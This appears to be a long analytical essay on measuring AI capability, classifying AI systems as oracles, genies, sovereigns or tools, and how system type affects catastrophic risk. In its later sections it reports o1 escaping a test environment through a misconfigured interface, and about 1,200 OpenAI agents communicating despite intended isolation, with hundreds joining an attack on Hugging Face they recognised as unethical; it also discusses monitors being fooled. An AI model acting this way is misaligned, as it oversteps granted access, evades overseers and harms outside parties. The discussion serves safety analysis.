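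Their method gives each model $m$ a single capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. If guessing earns nothing, the predicted score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units higher should score 88%, and a model one unit lower 27%. On a steeper benchmark, the same differences would produce larger differences in score. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took a harder one, the method can compare A with C through B.

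Ho and colleagues applied this to about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. They found the resulting order plausible, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro near the top in November 2025. They call the assumption of a single capability over-simplified. They also warn that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and that few benchmarks capture the complexity of real work.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. So even if the method is sound, the order of two models a point or two apart is doubtful.

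### A general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most of the others. Without this pattern, the index would be of little use. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores early in the twentieth century and called the statistical factor behind it *g*, for general intelligence.

David Ilić (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores of more than 1,200 language models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted the data better than one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a strong general factor and a weaker pattern beside it, in which some models were good at working as agents but relatively poor at mathematics and at interpreting images. He called this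 pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models were the clearest examples.

A single number can also help with forecasts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on past data. Some methods first predicted an overall measure, such as the main factor in benchmark scores or a chess-style rating, and then used it to predict performance on a particular test. Using the chess-style rating, the researchers forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would fix 87% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The best published results at that time were about 81%, so the forecast was somewhat high but still useful.

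By Boyd's standard, general capability would be a real kind if some common cause made abilities rise together. For language models, an obvious candidate is training a larger model on more text, which usually improves its law, chemistry and programming at the same time. But this cause operates only in some kinds of AI system. If Ilić had included thousands of chess engines and protein predictors, each good at only one task, he would have found a much weaker factor. The factor could also weaken among language models if developers found ways to improve some abilities without the others.

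### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject "linear" models of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw the opposite conclusion. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight them. A formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different figure.

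Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people don't expect. Image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture, are one example. Researchers can make these programs mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 indicated that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack intelligence.

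Language models have uneven abilities too. This pattern is commonly called "jagged intelligence", which is also the title of a piece in *The Yale Review*. In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to business consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better results. Another task looked about as hard to a person, but the researchers had chosen it because GPT-4 would get it wrong. On that task, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

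Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths that machines lack as long as AI and humans have different architectures. They therefore think that systems with superhuman abilities and significant gaps are much more likely than a superintelligence that is better than humans at virtually everything.

That prediction is weaker than their case against a single scale. A different architecture is a reason to expect a different pattern of abilities, but every ability in that pattern can still exceed the human level. Chess engines work nothing like a grandmaster's brain. For years they were excellent at calculation but poor at long-term strategy, a weakness human experts could exploit. The engines still have relative weaknesses, but a grandmaster now has no practical chance of winning a match against one.

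Much of the disagreement with Legg and Hutter disappears once the word "intelligence" is removed. Both sides can accept that systems have many separate abilities and that anyone can average them using a chosen set of weights. They can still disagree about whether a given average predicts how well a system will do on tasks not included in it. The studies of benchmark scores suggest that such averages predict this fairly well for language models built in similar ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a stronger case when the comparison includes people, animals and machines of very different designs.

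### Order without distances

A scale can rank things correctly and still misrepresent the distances between them. Geologists rate topaz 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10 on the Mohs scale of hardness, because each scratches the one before. Laboratory measurements show that the gap in hardness between corundum and diamond is several times the gap between topaz and corundum.

In the ECI, the distances come from the assumed S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. A slightly different curve might fit the results about as well and keep nearly the same order, but make those two gains equal. We can't tell from the benchmarks alone which version measures "real" capability.

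Another well-known measure is the time horizon, published by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR's figure was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6. That increase was larger in hours than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was also just a little more than one doubling, after many earlier ones. Both descriptions are correct about task length, but neither establishes that Opus 4.6 was more than twice as intelligent as Opus 4.5.

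Claims about acceleration depend on the distances between scores. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, so a real acceleration is plausible. But researchers also introduced many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning at about that time. If these tests separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests did, they may account for part of the acceleration.

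Some claims about progress require only that models can be ranked by capability. For example, to estimate how much computing power developers need to match last year's best model, researchers must be able to tell when two models are equally capable, but they don't need to know how much better one model is than another. Computing power is also measured in units that don't depend on the capability scale.

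### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

The question of a single scale became a practical one for the leading AI companies on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on limits that their models should not pass until safety research catches up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, could help define those limits.

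A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th one. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

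Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, because a program can store a text in less space by using short codes for whatever the model rates as likely. Pachocki argues that most modern AI methods are ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. The theory behind the Legg-Hutter score gives this view some support. AIXI combines an ideal predictor with a planner, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a language model on internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of the predictor.

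Pachocki also published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for the first time. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code kept out of training, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

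A sevenfold change in the slope does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Equal drops in loss may bring very different gains in ability. Also, a model trained on more code like OpenAI's would predict this sample better without necessarily improving at anything else.

Pachocki called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", but did not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Under his proposal, developers would stay within each limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools to monitor it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one of these measurements.

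On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

Perplexity is badly suited to a limit of this kind, because people are poor at the task it measures. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked volunteers to predict the next token in ordinary web text, and found them consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure AI passed the human level years ago, when it was still far below people at most useful work. We cannot tell from perplexity alone what a model with a loss of, say, 0.7 can do better than people.

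### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is only the first stage. Loss measures the model before the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results on tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

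The Rupture Brief and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, give the figures Kaplan used to make this point. The figures pair the loss of several OpenAI models with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, AECI.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
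| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, which oaoage lists as 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. These cases show that loss leaves something out. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is stronger evidence against a single scale, because the two measures rank the models in opposite orders, and adjusting the distances on either scale could not make them agree.

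OpenAI's tests from 2025 suggest why AI abilities do not always rise together. GPT-4.5 answered about 62% of the short factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA, and o3 about 49%. On a difficult mathematics competition, o3 scored about 92% and GPT-4.5 about 37%. Larger-scale pretraining had improved GPT-4.5's recall of facts, while reinforcement learning had made o3 much better at long chains of reasoning, so these abilities no longer fully shared the cause that had once made them rise together.

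The capability index is not neutral, since it also reduces many abilities to one number. According to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of an Anthropic model card, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI. If Anthropic had included more tests of factual knowledge and fewer of reasoning, GPT-4.5 would have come closer to o3. But it would be hard to find a sensible set of tests on which GPT-4o and o1 scored equally, and that comparison is enough to support Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning.

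Kaplan had other objections to a limit based on loss. Developers can change the figure by altering their training data or the format of the test. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so OpenAI's 0.9 can't be compared with Anthropic's, although the trends can. Kaplan's greatest concern was that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which he wrote "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards can find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend.

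Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. It studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' private models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies under a cap would have more reason to improve everything else.

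The two companies disagree less about measurement than they might appear to. Pachocki wanted other measures alongside perplexity, and Kaplan accepts that loss is informative. They still disagree about what companies would do under a cap, and Ivanov's result is only indirect evidence on that. Loss predicted capability well while developers were free to improve pretraining and reinforcement learning together. It might stop doing so if a rule gave them a reason to hold one back and advance the other.

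According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A regulator could set a separate limit for each, rather than combine them into one score, and require a company to stop when its model reached any of them. A lift can similarly have one limit for weight and another for the number of passengers. The regulator would still have to choose the measures and set the limits, but it would not need to decide how to weigh skill at evading monitors against research speed, or which of two models with different strengths is more intelligent.

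## Types by role and by structure

Names such as "oracle" and "sovereign" describe a system's role, while names such as "collective" and "mindplex" describe its structure. Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not show whether people use it to answer questions or to manage their bank accounts, or whether one copy is running or a million. Each name might refer to a different machine, or only to a different use of the same machine.

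### How the four roles work

Bostrom's oracle only answers questions, so its operators can "box" it by cutting it off from the internet, from machinery and from everyone except the people who read its answers. They could also restrict it to one subject, such as mathematics, or to answering yes, no or undecided. If they don't trust it, they can ask for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. They could also run several oracles with slightly different code and information, and read an answer only if all of them agree. Bostrom reasons that because there are many ways to deceive someone but only one truth, oracles that can't communicate would find it easier to agree on the truth than on a lie.

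A genie carries out a command, then waits for another. It is harder to box because it has to act. Bostrom wants it to follow the intention behind a command, since a very powerful genie that followed the literal wording could kill its user. A genie might also show its user the likely results and wait for confirmation.

A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and acts without waiting for commands. Boxing, or confining the system, is useless here, so safety depends almost entirely on the goals its designers gave it. A tool, in Bostrom's scheme, is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals, such as a spreadsheet that adds up a column of numbers.

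Bostrom then shows how easily one role turns into another. An operator who only asks a genie questions has an oracle. An oracle can give step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or write a genie's source code. A sovereign whose goal is to carry out the commands people would have given a genie behaves much like one. A genie's apparent advantage is that its user can order it to stop, but this works only if the fault is mild. If completing the present command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore the order. For Bostrom, the roles differ mainly in which safety precautions people can apply.

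Other writers divide the roles differently. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of genies. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a sovereign as an AI that acts on its own goals, whereas Bostrom's sovereign could pursue goals that its owner chose. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 15* listed GPS driving assistants as present-day genies, yet the best-known example of a tool AI is Google Maps. Nobody here disagrees about how a route planner works, so whether to call it a genie or a tool is a choice of words.

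### Karnofsky's proposal

Google Maps became the standard example in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky used it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone.

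He described tools and agents as two sets of instructions that start with the same calculation. In symbols, the program looks for the action

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}[P \mid A, D]$$

where $P$ is the quantity the user cares about, $D$ is a fixed set of data, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. An agent then carries out $A^{*}$. A tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from what follows it, and so could run even an AGI in "tool mode". IBM's Watson, for example, answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

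Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle. The oracles that the Institute discussed were agents, either confined against their goals or designed with the goal of answering helpfully. A tool would have no goals. If it needed more data, it would report which data to collect and why, and leave the collecting to people. Karnofsky argued that a tool should be the default picture of AGI because almost all software worked this way.

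### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, answered the following month that "just make suggestions" is easy to write in English but very hard to write as a program. Karnofsky's sketch did not explain how the system would understand what the user wants, predict the results of actions, find a good plan, or explain the plan. An agent needs almost the same abilities, so in Yudkowsky's view its designers would face most of the same problems.

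Finding the plan is harder than the formula suggests, because no computer can check every action. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and computer scientists took about 15 more to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdid humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much harder than comparing routes.

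The display step worried him too. When the chess computer Deep Blue chose a move, its full reasons were a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool has to select a few things to tell the user, so its designers have to give it a rule for doing so. A commenter showed how a plausible rule could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system replies that they will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

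A contributor to the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* objected that this system is still an agent, because it chose its words for their effect on the patient. In a tool, finding the answer and presenting it would be separate jobs. Grace makes the same point in *Superintelligence 16* with a system that looks for ways to make paperclips. If it searches for the sentence that would lead to the most paperclips once a person has read it, it will favour persuasive sentences. If it instead searches for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if carried out, persuasiveness won't count, and it will rank an effective plan that sounds appalling above a mediocre one that sounds attractive. People might still overlook a terrible side effect, but the system would not have designed the plan to hide it.

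This part of the dispute is substantive because, even without the words "tool" and "agent", the two sides disagree about whether anyone can build a powerful planner whose output does not depend on how that output will affect the reader.

### The pressure to let tools act

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if somebody can build tool AIs, agents would outcompete them for two reasons.

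The economic reason is Amdahl's law, with a person as the slow step. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, making the program infinitely fast can only double the overall speed unless the supervisor is removed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern reports, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

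How much this hurts performance depends on how often a person has to step in. Grace noted in *Superintelligence 15* that checking in once a day might make little difference, whereas approving every decision about the system's internal resources could make it hopelessly slow. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan within their means, those means include the AI itself, so the best plan it can recommend may be to let it act.

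Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. Similarly, an AI that chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think should learn more than one that can't make those choices. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always act as a tool by declining to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when declining is best, and it leaves out the value to an owner of a guarantee that the system *cannot* act.

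Much of the argument about intelligence also rests on a broad sense of "action". Gwern counts it as an action when a neural network concentrates its computation on one part of a picture. That is a choice, but it doesn't directly change anything in the outside world. If we call choices inside the computation action₁ and changes to the outside world action₂, a system could do a great deal of action₁ without permission for any action₂. Gwern replies that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and mentions that Google Maps changes the traffic when thousands of drivers follow its routes. But clear cases of action₁ and action₂ can still differ greatly without a sharp boundary between them.

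Recent models partly support Gwern's view. Reinforcement learning, which Gwern expected to matter, is probably why OpenAI's o1 was so much more capable than GPT-4o. But much of that training rewarded correct answers to math and programming problems, and a model can learn to think better from such training without access to anyone's accounts.

When *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* revisited the dispute in 2023, Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the default looked rather good, because the best general-purpose models mostly answered questions. The forecast looks worse now that companies sell agents that work for days. The economic argument has held up better.

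### Scientist AI

Karnofsky wanted to make a system a tool by leaving out the instruction to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing it through training, with a system called "Scientist AI". One part, a world model, generates theories that would explain the data. Another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true, given the question and its context. Developers would never reward the system for making anything happen.

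A prediction can still change the world; a published election forecast, for example, may affect how people vote. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might therefore learn to make self-fulfilling ones. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world. Operators could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. This answers Yudkowsky's worry about the display step more precisely than Karnofsky did, because the system would choose its answer as if nobody would read it.

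They suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent takes an action $a$ in a situation $c$, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid a, c) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest risk that people will accept. The system could also help scientists design experiments, because someone who knows how probable each result is under each theory can work out which experiment would best tell the theories apart. Bengio and colleagues think this makes agents unnecessary for scientific discovery. Gwern's argument implies that an agent with the same computing power would learn faster. Researchers could test that by giving both kinds of system the same scientific problem and the same budget.

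The proposal is a research plan, so it is uncertain whether training would produce such a system. Even if it did, a programmer could turn the system into an agent by writing a loop that queries Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve some result, carries out that action, and repeats. The whole system would then pursue a goal, even though Scientist AI itself would still have none.

### One model in several roles

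A similar loop already turns chatbots into agents. A language model produces only text (or numbers that other software converts into pictures and sound). To connect a model to an email account, a developer adds a list of permitted commands to its input. Ordinary software then scans the model's output for a correctly written command and runs it.

The same AI model can act as an oracle, a genie or a sovereign without any change to its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, answers questions in a chat window, and in August 2025 the company began testing a browser extension through which Claude can fill in forms and send email from the user's accounts. OpenAI had added a similar agent mode to ChatGPT a month earlier. A customer who asks such an assistant which flight to Lisbon is cheapest is using it as an oracle. If the customer then tells it to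 book the flight, it acts as a genie, and if the customer tells it to keep travel costs down for the rest of the year, it acts as a small sovereign.

Permissions alone don't determine how a system behaves. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that as developers train AIs to be more effective, the AIs become more driven and behave more like agents. It cites a 2024 security test in which o1 broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test. In OpenAI's account, the program that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start a new copy that printed the answer. Nobody had meant to give o1 that access, but a system that stopped at the first obstacle would not have used it.

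*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* opens by asking what is left of the distinction once people stop using either word. Two properties are left. One is how persistently the system pursues a result, which comes mostly from training. The other is which of its outputs take effect without a person's approval, which depends on permissions and the surrounding software. They resemble Grace's axes of goal-directedness and oversight, and they can vary separately:

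| | Software only displays the output | Software carries out commands |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained only to predict** | Scientist AI estimates the chance that a drug works | Scientist AI runs in a loop that carries out the action it rates highest |
| **Also trained to complete tasks** | Claude compares flights in a chat | Claude books a flight through the user's account |

Role and structure are correlated in practice, because companies train models on the kinds of task they plan to sell, and a model with no practice at using a web browser will probably use one badly. But they are separate properties. For example, GPT-3 had only learned to predict text, but programmers connected it to a computer's command line within weeks of its release in 2020.

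Writers use the word "tool" for both properties and a few more. Bostrom uses it for a system that was not built to pursue goals, whatever permissions it has. Karnofsky's tool displays its plans without carrying them out. Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for powerful systems that do not combine all of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it could be a tool in Aguirre's sense, although the reader who called GPS assistants genies classed self-driving cars as sovereigns.

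### Services and patchworks

Aguirre also suggests combining tools into larger systems that people can still oversee. The engineer Eric Drexler had developed the most detailed version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he called it "comprehensive AI services". Drexler imagined many separate services, such as one that translates documents and another that designs circuits. Each does a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services develop new ones, so when customers need a skill that no existing service has, the system as a whole can produce it.

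On this account, no single agent has to do everything, because the generality lies in the whole collection of services and its capacity to extend itself. AI could also speed up AI research without any program rewriting itself, because some services would improve others. Drexler did not claim that this would prevent people from building powerful agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

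Customers now buy separate services for translation, programming and legal research, but many of these run on the same general-purpose model with different instructions. The industry therefore fits Drexler's picture if we count products, but looks like a few very general systems if we count sets of weights.

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the other half in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Under their "patchwork" hypothesis, general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might plan the work, another search for company filings, a third extract the figures, and a fourth run the calculations. No agent could write the report alone, just as no employee could do all of a company's work.

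Whether a network is a patchwork is a question of fact that researchers could test. They could give each member the full range of tasks, along with all the network's tools and computing power. If one member does nearly as well alone as the network does, that model was already general, and the network is a way of dividing up its work. If every member fails at tasks that the network can do, the generality depends on how the members are connected. In that case, a laboratory that tested only individual models would underestimate what they can do together.

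Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, include large collectives of agents among their four possible paths from AGI to ASI. They decline to separate an individual ASI from a collective, which is reasonable for their purpose because we can test whether a system outperforms 20,000 experts without deciding how many minds it contains.

### Counting copies

For other purposes the number matters, but it is unclear what to count. A data centre typically loads one set of weights onto a group of chips, which then handles many conversations at once. The next message in a conversation may go to a different group of chips. So counting models, machines and conversations gives three different numbers.

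Memory complicates the count further, because operators can copy it along with the code, and ordinary ways of counting people don't cover such cases. If someone makes a thousand copies of a working agent at noon, they all start with the same record of the morning, but by evening their records of the afternoon differ. Genewein and colleagues mention that copies could even average the changes that learning makes to their weights.

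*Superintelligence 5* lists well-aligned goals as another possible benefit of duplication. But identical copies can still work against each other if they have different instructions or information. The port of the program Bun, in which Claude agents translated half a million lines of code, shows how the counts come apart:

| What to count | In the Bun port | What it helps predict |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights | One model | Whether the same blind spot turns up everywhere |
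| Agents running at once | Up to about 64 | How quickly they finish work that they can divide |
| Separate working memories | Roughly one per agent, plus the shared files | What one agent can find that another has missed |
| Goals | One project, but different assignments | Whether agents help or obstruct each other |

Separate memories helped the reviewing agents catch mistakes, but shared weights did not stop some agents from undoing each other's edits.

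For judging answers, the first row matters most. Suppose $n$ copies each estimate some quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is $\rho$. Averaging the estimates is then only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If their errors are uncorrelated, a thousand copies are worth a thousand independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about ten, and at 0.5 about two. Bostrom's panel of oracles therefore needs members with different code and information, since a thousand copies of one oracle might all make the same mistake.

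"How many AIs are there?" therefore has a single answer only for a particular row of the table. A manager estimating a deadline needs the number of agents at work, while an auditor looking for a second opinion needs the number of different models.

### Which names are worth keeping

"Oracle", "genie" and "sovereign" pass the independence test as names for ways of running a system, because the role can change while the model's weights and abilities stay the same. They mostly fail as names for machines, though they support a few predictions. If a system is an oracle, its output can affect the world only through the people and programs that receive it, so an inspector knows where to look. But the label doesn't help the inspector predict how accurate the answers are or whether the system chose them to influence the reader. The label can also quickly become outdated, for example if the owner connects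 the system to an email account.

The part of the tool idea that concerns training is a better basis for identifying a distinct kind of machine. If developers managed to build a system that only predicts, it should behave differently from a task-trained agent in many situations, for example when a permitted method fails. Those differences would have a common cause in training, as Boyd's account of kinds requires. Bengio and colleagues call this property "non-agentic", which is clearer than "tool" because people also use "tool" for an ordinary agent that has to ask before it acts.

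Among the names for structures, "patchwork" is worth keeping because it helps readers predict that tests of single models will miss some of what the network can do. "Comprehensive AI services" is useful if the writer specifies whether the services are separate models or one model under several brand names. "Collective" alone supports few predictions because it covers both sixty-four copies of one model and sixty-four agents from rival companies. A fault in one company's training would affect every one of the copies but perhaps only one of the rival agents.

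## Whether the type changes the risk

This section concerns catastrophic risks, in which AI systems kill very many people or take control away from humanity. To protect themselves against their own systems, AI companies have staff review what a system is doing and stop it if necessary, use software to keep separate agents apart, and have experts check the results. If speed, number and quality each weaken a different safeguard, Bostrom's labels would pass two of the earlier tests. They would help a safety team predict which safeguard will fail, and learning the type would change how the team spends its money.

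### Speed and human review

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models stop as well.

Reaching that decision takes much longer. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring software detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. A system could therefore keep running for about an hour after the software detected a problem, and the halt itself would take 1% of that time.

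The amount of work a system can do before it stops is

$$W = n\,v\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $v$ is their speed compared with a person and $t$ is the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The table converts both delays into hours of human work.

| System | During the 35-second halt | During the whole hour |
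|---|---|---|
| One agent at 10 times human speed | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| One agent at 100 times human speed | 58 minutes | 100 hours |
| 1,200 agents at human speed | 12 hours | 1,200 hours |
| 1,200 agents at 100 times human speed | 1,170 hours | 120,000 hours |

The last figure is about 60 working years. Cutting the halt from 35 seconds to one second would hardly change the figures in the right-hand column, so a company that is worried about fast systems has to speed up the decision.

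OpenAI already uses automated systems to monitor its models. Its detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. The company estimates that this uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models. It also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. An automated monitor can run on the same hardware as the system it watches, so it can keep up however fast that system runs. But the company then has to trust the monitor's judgement, and a cleverer system might fool the monitor.

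There is little evidence so far that speed alone has beaten human reviewers. OpenAI's halt system shows that the company thinks minutes could matter, but not that any model has used those minutes to escape. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days attacking the company Hugging Face, so an employee who was watching would have had time to step in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI staff, the agents had worked together for months beforehand, apparently without the company knowing. Faster reviewers would not have helped if they were not watching the agents.

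Amodei notes that the physical world, or the software a system interacts with, may also slow down a fast system. But if a single action does the damage, such as publishing a stolen file, even stopping the system completely a few seconds later would be too late.

### Number and isolation

The best evidence about large groups comes from the same incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR, the group that measures time horizons, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

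Their most important finding for the question of types is that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably have failed. Grace had argued that one fast mind can do whatever a group can, and here is a case where it apparently couldn't. The reason they give is that some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances at their assigned task, and passed on what they learned. A lone agent that ruins its own run can't carry on with the lesson. (Someone who could restart it with its memory intact would remove this disadvantage, but then the series of restarted agents begins to look like a group.)

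The agents also shared inclinations. Of the 533 agents active in the group during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. More people would probably refuse in a crowd of 500 strangers. The agents came from only a few models, and copies of a model tend to respond to the same argument in the same way. The panel of oracles has the same correlation problem, but there the shared failure is a wrong answer rather than joining an attack.

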